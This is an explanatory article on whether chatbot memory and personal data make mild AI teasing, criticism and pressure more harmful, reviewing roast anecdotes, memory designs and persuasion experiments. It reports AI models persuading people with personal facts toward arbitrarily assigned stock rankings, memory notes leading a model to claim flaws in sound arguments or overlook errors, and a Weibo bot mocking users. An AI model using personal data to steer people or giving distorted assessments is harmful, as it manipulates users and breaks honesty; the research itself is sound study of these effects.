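# How personal data changes the harm of mild AI teasing, criticism and pressure

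## What is being measured when a chatbot that knows you teases you

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. Their makers use it to fit answers to the user, which is called personalization. But a model with access to someone's abandoned projects, debts or family quarrels can also joke about them, bring them into a criticism, or press the person to do something about them. Most such remarks are mild. Whether they do more harm as the model gets more personal data is an open question in AI safety, largely because it is hard to say what "more harm" would mean.

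Two journalists at the technology site TechRadar asked ChatGPT for a "roast", a run of comic insults delivered on request, and published accounts of the results. In *'I'm just Clippy with a makeover and a caffeine problem,' says ChatGPT*, Lance Ulanoff reports that he typed "Roast me" and got jokes about software updates and about people who clap when the plane lands. He found it "so impersonal". When he asked for something harsher and more personal, the list got longer but fitted him no better. One jibe, about being too online, stung, but the rest "bore so little relation to me that it had no bite at all".

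In TechRadar's *I tried letting ChatGPT roast me*, Eric Hal Schwartz asked ChatGPT to roast him based on his past conversations. The jokes mocked his habit of taking up hobbies and dropping them, and his weakness for systems that promise to organise his life: "Your to-do list isn't a list anymore. It's an invasive species." Schwartz thought the jokes worked because they were about patterns he already recognised in himself.

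These anecdotes make a weak comparison. The two men have different histories and tastes in jokes, and both asked for insults, which changes what an insult means. OpenAI's rules for its models allow for this. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user's request for a roast should generally outrank the default policy against abuse. Schwartz also does not report any hurt. He was amused, thought the first attempt fairly tame, and went back to a bookbinding project he had let slide. He describes the insults as accurate, but it remains to be shown that accuracy and hurt go together.

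A third account comes closer to hurt. In Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT's viral roast prompt*, Amanda Caswell asked ChatGPT to be brutally honest about what holds her back most. The answer was "uncomfortably accurate" enough that she kept it private, though she noticed that it told her nothing new and seemed to echo her self-doubt. She then had ChatGPT sort each criticism into fact, assumption or distorted thinking. Many turned out to be assumptions and lost much of their force. So a remark can feel accurate because it matches what someone already fears, whether or not it is true.

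### Mild outputs, and why filters pass them

A mild output is teasing, criticism or pressure that an ordinary content filter would allow and that wouldn't bother most people if it came from a stranger. "You own more planners than plans" is a tease. "The second half of this essay repeats the first" is a criticism. "You should ring your mother today; putting it off won't make it easier" is pressure.

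A content filter is a program, usually a smaller AI model, that scores a message against a list of unwanted kinds of content. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories for the filter OpenAI offers developers, covering harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Harassment is the category nearest to teasing, and OpenAI defines it as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target". The joke about planners falls well outside that definition. Making the filter strict enough to catch such remarks would be a poor remedy, because a filter that blocked the remark about the essay would also block most of what people want from an editor.

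The filter accepts text and images but has no separate input for facts about the person reading the message. It gives "You should ring your mother today" the same score whether the reader's mother is in good health or died last month.

Some evidence that this matters in practice comes from Comment Robert, a chatbot on the Chinese social network Weibo that replies to people's posts uninvited. One user hoping to win a ticket lottery for a concert got the reply "May every city on your music map be marked 'sold out'." *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,946 exchanges that users had submitted to an online group calling itself the Robert Victims Alliance. Robert's replies had low average scores on Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a general audience is to find a text toxic or insulting. The researchers then read a sample of exchanges,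 concentrating on those where the user had reacted with anger or discomfort. They found replies that had scored as harmless but that users took as mockery, including exaggerated praise of ordinary posts.

People who join a group with that name and send in screenshots are not typical, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such reactions are. It does show that low filter scores and hurt feelings can occur together.

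### How personal context reaches a model

A language model does not normally retain anything about a user between conversations. It answers using the text it receives, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything else the surrounding software has added. Personal context is information in that text about a particular user. It enters the text in four main ways, and most products combine them.

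The most direct way to give a chatbot personal data is to put a profile in the system prompt, the text a model reads before the user's first message. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), describes how this worked in ChatGPT at the time. The software kept a detailed summary of past conversations, updated it often, and gave it to the model at the start of each new chat. Willison got ChatGPT to print his summary. It included his home town, his interest in databases and his fondness for pelicans, and it classed nine of his last 121 messages as "bad interaction quality". He had discovered the feature when he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. The sign isn't hurtful, but it shows that a stored fact can appear in an answer to a request that didn't call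 for it.

Saved notes are an older method. ChatGPT began keeping them in April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. The model wrote them during a chat, mostly on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats to keep a running picture of the user. The company began rolling out a much stronger version on 4 June 2026, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026). Claude saves notes by topic during the chat and leaves out sensitive subjects such as health unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, which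 found that the AI had initiated most of them and that psychological or personal details were common.

Retrieval works differently, because the software searches past chats only when there is a request to answer. It then adds the relevant passages to the text the model reads. Claude searches past chats this way. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives an example from ChatGPT, in which a liking for Thai food, mentioned once, may shape the answer when the user later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT fetches context when that seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching a user's history for every reply, as OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains.

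Connected accounts also give chatbots material that the user never typed into a chat. ChatGPT can draw on Gmail, and Google lists Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube as sources for Gemini. Gemini 3 could read about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that many times over (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). Google's software therefore selects the pieces that look relevant and fits them into the available space.

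"More personal data" can therefore mean that a company stores more about someone, that the software fetches more of it for a given answer, or that more of it appears in what the model writes. These don't always increase together. Ulanoff saw this when he tried his roast on Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had access to nearly two decades of his tweets, but it joked about oatmeal and his haircut.

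### Frequency, wording and reception

If users of a chatbot with memory end up more hurt than users of one without, at least three things could explain the difference.

The model may tease, criticise or press people more often once it has personal context. This is the frequency effect, and there is a striking example of it in work by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*. In their experiment, simulated users told a model about a setback that lenient feedback had caused, such as a failed exam, and complained of getting reassurance when they needed correction. The model wrote itself a note about this. In a fresh session, with the note loaded, it then assessed arguments that were in fact sound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 asserted flaws in about 1% of them without a note and in about 60% with one. That is a rise of 59 percentage points, a percentage point being the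 plain difference between two percentages. (Going from 1% to 2% is a rise of one percentage point, even though the rate has doubled.)

Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. With those notes loaded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the errors in 29% of wrong mathematical solutions, up from 22%. So whether memory makes criticism more or less frequent depends on what the memory contains. No people received these responses, so the experiment doesn't show how the extra criticism would have felt.

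The wording effect is the change in what a remark says when the model has personal data. "You own more planners than plans" could apply to many people. A model that has read the user's chats can write "Bookbinding, sourdough, Portuguese: which one are we giving up this week?" Most of the difference between Ulanoff's roast and Schwartz's looks like a wording effect, though nobody held other factors constant.

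In the reception effect, the same words are felt differently depending on who receives them or what that person thinks the model knows. "You never finish anything" sounds more like a finding, and less like a guess, from a chatbot that holds two years of the user's plans than from one the user opened five minutes ago. The recipient's circumstances matter as much. Venkatachary lists missing a major life change among Gemini's known faults, and gives the example of the model suggesting an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. The suggestion contains no teasing, and a happy couple would welcome the same sentence.

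Users can also be wrong about whether a chatbot has their personal data. Someone who has forgotten that memory is switched on may hear a generic line that happens to fit them as generic. Another user may take the same line as proof that the chatbot has been keeping track of them, even though the model had no personal context.

### Potency as a difference of differences

Potency is how much a mild output affects its recipient, compared with a neutral message given under the same conditions. The comparison is needed because a chatbot that knows a lot about someone may unsettle them before it says anything unkind.

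The following example uses invented numbers. People read one message from a chatbot and rate how hurt they feel on a scale from 0 to 10. The message is either a tease or neutral, and the model either has personal context about the reader or does not.

| Invented average hurt scores | Neutral message | Tease | Effect of the tease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal context | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| With personal context | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

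Without personal context the tease adds 1.0 to the hurt that people report anyway. With it, the tease adds 2.0. Potency has therefore risen by 1.0. Writing T and N for the average scores after a tease and after a neutral message, with the subscript 1 for "with personal context" and 0 for "without":

$$\text{change in potency} = (T_1 - N_1) - (T_0 - N_0) = (3.5 - 1.5) - (2.0 - 1.0) = 1.0$$

The tease scores 3.5 with personal data and 2.0 without it, a rise of 1.5. Personal data also raises the score for the neutral message by 0.5. That half point is the discomfort of being known at all, so only the remaining 1.0 reflects how personal data changes the effect of the teasing.

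Comparing only the teases can also understate the increase in potency, and there is some reason to think it might. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through five days of using AI models, some personalised with summaries of earlier conversations and some with survey answers. People whose model had the summaries found it less creepy than people using an unpersonalised one, while the survey-based version may have increased regret about sharing information. If familiarity puts users at ease, the neutral score might fall with personal context, say from 1.0 to 0.5, while the tease's score rises from 2.0 to 2.5. Comparing only the teases would then give an increase of 0.5, although potency has again gone up by 1.0.

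Potency is measured per remark, so it excludes the effect of frequency, but total harm depends on both. A change in potency reflects both wording and reception if the model writes a new tease in each condition, but only reception if everyone reads the same tease. The subtraction also assumes that a step from 1 to 2 on the scale means as much as a step from 2 to 3, which is a strong assumption when people are rating their own feelings.

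To fill in such a table with real numbers, researchers would want a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets which version. Ulanoff and Schwartz differ in many ways besides the information ChatGPT had about them. If researchers assign enough people at random, such differences roughly even out between the groups, and they can attribute the remaining gap to the treatment. The control group doesn't get the treatment, which here means their model has no personal context.

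Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert the difference between two group averages into an effect size, d, by dividing it by the spread of individual scores. A d of about 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. If individual scores in the invented example had a spread of 2 points, the tease would have an effect of d = 0.5 without personal context and d = 1.0 with it. Real effects can be far smaller. *Tailored to you* counted how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the AI, and its personalised groups differed from the control group by d = 0.05 and d = 0.07, too little to distinguish from chance.

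No published experiment appears to have tested all four cells for a mild tease or criticism from an AI, or repeated the test with increasing amounts of personal data. Much of the disagreement about the likely result is between two views. One is that personal data amplifies a model's influence, so remarks drawn from a user's own life will hurt more. The other is that it adds little, because most of a message's effect comes from things that would work on anybody.

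## The view that personal data makes a model's influence stronger

Advertisers and political campaigns have long tried to tailor their messages to their audiences. Researchers who study this focus on advertisements, appeals and arguments, and rarely mention teasing. They hold that a message moves people more when it fits what they care about. If so, a chatbot with two years of someone's conversations has better material than most advertisers ever had, and its teasing and nagging might be stronger for the same reason.

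### Why a fitting message should work better

In *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, Teeny and Matz (2026) define personalized persuasion as tailoring a message's content to one person's preferences, needs and motivations. Psychologists call the fit between message and person "matching". According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, matching makes a message seem more relevant and leads people to relate it to themselves.

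*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises a standard theory in which people either weigh the arguments in a message or go by cues such as how credible the source seems. They are more likely to weigh the arguments when the subject concerns them personally. Closer attention doesn't always lead to agreement, because someone who reads a bad argument closely may like it less, and someone who recognises an attempt at persuasion may resist it.

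The theory also implies that some kinds of personal data should help more than others. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Jacob Teeny argues that demographic facts such as age may be too broad to be very useful, and that values and preferences should be more useful. His example is a science-fiction fan who gets an advertisement for a fantasy film because the genres seem close, but who can't stand dragons and elves. By the same reasoning, a joke about people in their forties should affect a listener less than a joke about the listener's own unfinished novels.

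Until recently, personalized persuasion was hard because a persuader had to find out what each person was like and then write a different message for each. Language models make the writing easy, and chatbots may also help persuaders learn about people, who often write to them as they would to a confidant. Teeny adds that too much personalization could backfire if people find it invasive or creepy, so even a leading proponent doesn't expect every extra fact to increase influence.

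### The advertising experiments

Much of the claim's reputation comes from three Facebook campaigns that Matz, Kosinski and colleagues reported in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017). Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes, the pages and topics that users had endorsed, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database of Likes and personality scores to pick out Likes typical of introverts ("Stargate") and of extraverts ("Making People Laugh").

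The first campaign advertised beauty products to women. Some ads suited extraverts and others introverts, and each kind went to both audiences. The campaign reached 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. Women who saw an ad that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched ad, with about 15 purchases per 100,000 people compared with 10. Matching made no difference to clicks.

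The second campaign advertised a crossword app and matched its ads to openness, a trait that covers curiosity and a taste for novelty. People who saw a matching ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app, mostly because the matching had a strong effect on people low in openness. The third campaign advertised a puzzle game with a rather introverted audience. The researchers replaced the company's noisy slogan with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?", and installations rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached.

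Matz and her co-authors regard these figures as conservative because they judged each person by a single Like. But the first two campaigns compared matching ads with clashing ones, so some of the gap could come from clashing ads putting people off. If so, a neutral ad might have done nearly as well as a matching one. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. They argued that the designs did not adequately control for other differences that could accompany both the targeting and the purchases, which makes it hard to attribute the difference in purchases to the matching.

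Later experiments had a language model write the messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across studies with 1,788 people, they ran 33 tests of whether people responded better to messages matched to them. People did so in 30 tests, and in 20 the effect was statistically significant, meaning it was too large to easily attribute to chance.

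Their last study is the most useful here because it compared personalized ads with generic ones. The researchers already had personality scores for 297 people, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad based on their most distinctive trait. For a weekend in Rome, the personalized ad scored higher than the generic one by d = 0.16 on persuasiveness and d = 0.19 on how much people said they would pay. For a pair of trainers, the differences were 0.08 and 0.10, which could be chance. These are small effects on what people say about an ad, produced by a far weaker model than today's using one trait per person. The researchers had tried giving ChatGPT fuller profiles, but it wrote a separate sentence for each trait.

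Political ads show a similar pattern. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, samples of 440 and 804 people rated real Facebook ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their level of openness. Again, people were rating the messages, and someone can rate a message as persuasive without changing their mind.

### The GPT-4 debates

A debate is more like a chatbot conversation than an advertisement is. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate propositions online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant to debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, and randomly chose whether that opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They instructed GPT-4 to use the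 facts "astutely". Each participant defended an assigned side for about ten minutes and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The most often quoted result is an 81.2% rise in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the number of people who agree more rises by less than 81.2%. If 30 people in 100 end up above some level of agreement after debating a human, their odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. An 81.2% rise takes the odds to 0.78, which is about 44 people in 100.

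More importantly, the figure sets GPT-4 with personal data against a human without any. Those opponents differ in two ways at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of facing GPT-4. All four conditions are needed:

| Opponent | Had the six facts? | Odds of greater agreement, relative to a human without the facts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | (reference) | |
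| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Comparing the bottom two rows gives the effect of personal data on GPT-4. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the facts than without them. The interval around that estimate runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, and the P value is 0.07. This means, roughly, that if the facts made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, which is above the 5% threshold researchers usually use.

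Because of a calculation error, the paper originally gave this P value as 0.04 and concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the unpersonalized version. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the error in an *Author Correction* (September 2026) and now advise caution about attributing the advantage to personalization alone. Older accounts of the trial will still give the stronger conclusion. Some also give the figure as 81.7% or 82%, which comes from the 2024 working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, with 820 participants. That figure also compares GPT-4 with humans.

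The estimated effect is fairly large but very uncertain. Personal data may have had no effect, or it may have doubled the odds, and the text written by the participants and GPT-4 doesn't show which. GPT-4's arguments were much the same with and without the personal data on measures such as analytical tone and pronoun use, so if the data helped, it probably did so by changing which arguments GPT-4 chose.

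People who hold the amplification view can reply that the trial gave GPT-4 limited data. Robert West, one of its authors, makes this point in EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, where he calls the six facts "only a proxy of what more an AI model could know about you". All six are also demographic or close to it, and Teeny expects that sort of data to help least. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring political messages to demographics, but they wrote in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they expected other experiments to find one.

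That expectation is reasonable, but few experiments had tested it. Hölbling and colleagues pooled twelve estimates comparing language models with human persuaders, and only the one from these debates involved a personalized model.

### The stock-ranking experiment

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports a much better test of personal data. The researchers asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order was defensible. For each company, participants received market data, a case for buying and a case against. After ranking the companies, they discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4 and then ranked them again.

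The software assigned the model a ranking to argue for by rotating through the six possible orders, regardless of the participant's preference. The model followed a fixed script in which it opened with the full ranking, supported the top choice, compared first with second and second with third, restated the criteria and summed up. It could use only the evidence that participants also had.

The experiment varied the model's style and the personal context it used. For half the participants, the model adapted its tone to their personality scores, using exclamation marks and emojis for extraverts, for example. The other half got a flat, plain tone. For half the participants, the personal context included age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, income, household and values, and the model had to tie every reply to at least one concrete fact about the person's life. It might tell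 someone who valued stability that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

Crossing the two factors gives four groups of 60, which is called a two-by-two design. It lets researchers estimate each effect separately, and check whether one depends on the other. Rahman and colleagues report totals from which the number of people who changed their ranking in each group follows:

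| Changed their ranking | Without personal context | With personal context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 16 of 60 (27%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Style matched to personality | 26 of 60 (43%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Both styles together | 42 of 120 (35.0%) | 71 of 120 (59.2%) |

Personal context raised the share who reconsidered by 24 percentage points. Matched style seemed to help a little, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

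Participants moved closer to the AI's ranking of the companies on average, and personal context roughly doubled the odds of moving further toward it (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). This suggests that the AI persuaded them, rather than that hearing about their own income and household unsettled them into reordering the companies at random. The assigned ranking was unrelated to each participant's own, so random reordering would have left them no closer to it on average.

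The researchers measured distance by adding up how many places each company would have to move. Swapping two neighbours counts as 2, and the maximum is 4. Average movement toward the AI rose from 0.98 to 1.48, which is one extra swap of neighbours for every four people and an effect size (d) of about 0.3.

This study is more convincing than the earlier work because so much stayed the same between the groups. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument did not depend on the personal context, and a separate AI model that checked all 240 transcripts found that the amount of evidence used was equivalent. The control group's AI also had the person's first ranking and their reasons for it. The study therefore compares a model that responds to what someone says about the task with one that also uses details of their life.

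There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. With 60 people in each group, the interval for the main effect runs from a modest increase to more than a tripling of the odds. The study used one task, one model and a conversation of at most ten minutes, and nobody's money was at stake. The facts were supplied together, so it is unclear which of them mattered. It is also unclear whether they needed to be true of the person, since no group got someone else's. Few people would put up with an everyday chatbot that mentioned their circumstances in every reply.

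Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. These ratings shifted toward the AI's favourite by 27.4 points without personal context and 27.6 with it. So the personal facts changed how people ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest. Personal context may mainly affect close decisions, in which case its effect on a firmly held view could be much smaller.

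### Influence that ratings of the AI miss

After the conversation, participants rated the quality of the AI's responses, the correctness of its advice, its intelligence, its likeability, their trust in its performance, their trust in its morals, and whether they would come back to it. Personal context did not detectably change any of these seven ratings. Response quality, for instance, averaged 5.92 out of 7 without it and 5.86 with it. For every rating except likeability, Rahman and colleagues could also rule out a difference larger than d = 0.4, a limit they set after collecting the data.

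A company that only asked users whether they liked the chatbot would have found no effect of personalization here, although the personalized version changed far more decisions. Similarly, someone might rate a mild roast as funny and the chatbot as good company, but still brood on one of the jokes that evening. A study of harm therefore has to measure the effects on users as well as their opinion of the product.

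Some of what people say about themselves can still be trusted. An eighth question asked how much the AI had influenced them, and the average answer rose from 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7. People could tell that something had happened, but they didn't think measurably better or worse of the AI for it.

Nor did noticing the personalization seem to protect them. Participants with personal context were well aware that the advice drew on information about them, scoring it 5.57 out of 7 against 3.39 in the control condition. People whose first ranking was further from the AI's also moved further toward it, even though they were more inclined to think its advice wrong. (Part of that is arithmetic, since they had more room to move.)

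Studies that told people about the targeting found much the same. In one of Matz and colleagues' ChatGPT studies, some participants were told that an AI had written the ads to suit particular personalities, and ads that matched their own personality kept most of their appeal. The finding of another study is in its title, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. A notice that a chatbot's memory is on would probably do little by itself to weaken the chatbot's influence.

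### From influence to harm

None of these experiments involved teasing, and none measured hurt. To conclude from them that personal data makes mild outputs more harmful, one has to accept five premises:

1. A message that uses facts about someone's life seems more relevant to that person than a general one.
2. This makes the message more influential, even when its evidence and its recommendation stay the same.
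3. Chatbots with memory hold such facts and use them when they tease, criticise or press people.
4. What makes an argument more persuasive also makes a tease or a criticism hurt more. **This premise still needs evidence.**
5. The extra influence or hurt leaves the person worse off.

The claim about relevance has decent support. The claim about influence is supported by one well-controlled experiment and several weaker ones, but in much larger political experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that other factors mattered more than personal data (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*). The roast that Schwartz got from ChatGPT shows that chatbots can use stored personal data on request, but not how often they do so uninvited.

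The argument is strongest for pressure, because pressure is already an attempt to persuade. An AI that says "You should ring your mother today" is trying to change what someone does, just as the AI in the stock experiment was, so the argument hardly needs its fourth premise. The last premise is still a problem. Every ranking of the three companies was defensible, so nobody in the experiment was worse off for being persuaded, and a person who gives in and rings their mother may be glad of it. Pressure does harm only if it pushes someone toward something that is bad for them or is unpleasant in itself.

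Teasing and criticism depend much more on the fourth premise. Unlike an argument, which works when the listener accepts it, a jibe can hurt someone who thinks it unfair. Some evidence suggests that influence and bad feeling can occur together. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment on charitable giving by Genç and colleagues, in which pessimistic chatbots lowered people's mood, and the lower mood predicted larger donations. But the gloom came from the chatbots' personality and involved no personal data.

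The stock experiment did not measure mood. Its closest measure was the likeability rating, which was lower (d = 0.24) when the AI referred to people's lives. The personal approach may have lowered the rating, but with 240 participants the difference could also be chance.

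## The view that personal data adds little

Several of the experiments behind the amplification view were small, or compared a well-fitting message with a badly fitting one. Some larger and longer studies have found that personal data makes little difference. On this view, a chatbot's influence comes mainly from things like having plenty of arguments or a friendly manner. If that also holds for mild outputs, a joke should hurt about as much whether the chatbot has two years of someone's history or none.

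### The 77,000-person persuasion experiments

The largest body of evidence comes from politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model trying to change their minds, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The models' persuasive effect, measured as the gap between the two groups' final ratings, averaged 9.4 points.

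The researchers personalized the models in three ways:

- **Prompting.** They added the participant's starting rating, and the participant's written reasons for it, to the text the model read.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained models further on earlier conversations, about half of which came with information about the participant. This included the rating and the reasons, plus age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to them.
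- **A reward model.** This is a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and the software sent the one with the best prediction. In a random half of cases, the reward model could also use the participant's information.

Pooling all three, personalization added 0.43 points of persuasion, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than one point in any experiment. The interval excludes zero, so personal data probably did help, but with this many participants even a tiny effect becomes visible. This one is about a twentieth of the average persuasive effect. Other changes to the model did much more:

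| Change to the model | Added persuasion (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this pattern to information density, their term for the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. They randomly gave the models one of eight prompts, each with a different persuasion strategy. The prompts that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. At that rate, all the information the models had about a participant added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims.

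Two of the prompts called for a kind of tailoring. In moral reframing, the model ties its position to the listener's moral values, and in deep canvassing it starts by drawing out the listener's views. Both did worse than a prompt that told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Perhaps a model that uses its turns to ask questions has fewer left for evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that took part in the research, reached a similar conclusion for policymakers. Its *How do AI models persuade?* reports that a model's persuasiveness depends more on how developers train and prompt it than on its size or its use of personal data.

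This is strong evidence about arguments over policy, but there are two reasons to be careful in applying it to chatbots with memory. First, the models without personal data still talked with each participant for about seven turns, in which people could explain their views and reasons. The experiments therefore measured what personal data adds to a conversation, which is less than it would add to a message written with no knowledge of the person. Second, the data covered only political opinions and background facts, not debts, hobbies or family, whereas the AI in Rahman and colleagues' stock-ranking experiment had to mention a concrete fact about the person's life in every reply.

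It's also unclear what information density would mean for a joke. A model arguing about rail fares can use many facts that have nothing to do with the listener, but the only facts in a tease like "Bookbinding, sourdough, Portuguese: which one are we giving up this week?" are about the listener. If specific facts give words their force, a tease may depend on personal data in a way that a policy argument doesn't.

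### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked beyond persuasion and studied whether people grow attached to a chatbot and whether using it affects their wellbeing. They separately varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged a relationship with the user and whether it had a memory.

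The usual way to make a chatbot friendlier is to add an instruction to its prompt, but this gives only rough control, and users can undo it by asking for something else. The researchers used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers. The researchers generated thousands of pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair warm and personal and the other cool and functional. From these they trained a list of numbers, $v$, to add to the model's own numbers at one layer:

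$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is what the layer would normally pass on, and $h'$ is what it passes on after steering. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. At $\lambda = 0$ the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaves as usual. Positive values make warm replies more likely, and negative values cool ones.

In a check with 297 people, ratings of how much the model sought a relationship rose linearly with the steering dose, while its replies stayed coherent. The steering was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, its relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only a prompt.

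The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who chatted with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each person to one of five levels of model warmth, from −1 to +1, and to discuss either emotional topics or politics. It also randomised whether the model had summaries of their earlier chats, including personal facts, preferences, emotions and the advice it had already given.

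A dose-response curve plots an outcome against the dose. The curves for the model's appeal and people's attachment to it both rose, peaked at a dose of about +0.5, and then fell. The model was less appealing at +1, perhaps because people found such displays of feeling from a machine excessive.

Adding chat history changed much less. It had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or on their emotional and social health after a month. It made the model seem a little more like a friend than a tool, by 3.0 points out of 100 (95% interval 0.5 to 5.5), but warm models scored 14.5 points higher than cold ones on the same question. People whose model had a memory also rated AI assistants 4.5 points higher on how conscious they seem.

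Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, they gave average ratings of 83.6 out of 100 with chat history and 33.0 without it. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points more personalized than those with a cold one. A friendly manner can therefore create some of the impression of being known, which matters for the reception effect.

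Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of warmth but only two of memory, on and off, so their trial can't show how the effect changes with the amount of personal data. If the effect also rises and then falls, comparing none with a lot could give a result near zero even though a moderate amount has an effect. The small shift towards friendship is also hard to interpret, because people often enjoy teasing from a friend that they would resent from a stranger, but a friend's criticism can hurt more.

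### Five days of relationship advice

Google DeepMind's trial, *Tailored to you*, comes closer to subjects where a careless remark might hurt. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One day they discussed a time when someone had hurt them, and on another they discussed a difficult conversation they needed to have.

The control group's chatbot kept no information from one day to the next. The memory group's chatbot had a running summary of the person's earlier sessions. The survey group's chatbot had a summary of a questionnaire that took people about 26 minutes and covered personality, values, work, hobbies and events of the past year, such as a divorce, a serious illness or a large financial loss. That is far more personal information than the six facts GPT-4 had in the debates.

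People in both personalized groups could tell that the chatbot had information about them (d = 0.67 with memory and 0.79 with the survey), but they felt hardly any closer to it than the control group did (d = 0.03 and 0.08). They also didn't detectably regret sharing information more than the control group did (d = 0.08 and 0.13), or accept more of the chatbot's impossible suggestions. Closeness increased over the five days in all three groups, so repeated use increased closeness more than personalization did.

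The tests reported in the paper's text do not support two claims in the caption of its main chart, that memory makes the chatbot less creepy and that survey data may increase regret. The P value for memory and creepiness is 0.15, so the apparent drop could easily be chance. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that familiarity puts users at ease, but there was also no sign that being known made them uncomfortable.

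The researchers found some differences in exploratory analyses, which they had not planned in advance or corrected for the number of tests. A few such results will look significant by chance. The memory group accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions (d = 0.17), and the number of personal details they gave away rose faster from day to day. Both personalized groups finished the study less inclined than the control group to think it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots (d = −0.23 with memory and −0.16 with the survey). In the only planned comparison between groups that remained significant after correction, the survey group ended up more comfortable than the control group about consulting human experts (d = 0.29).

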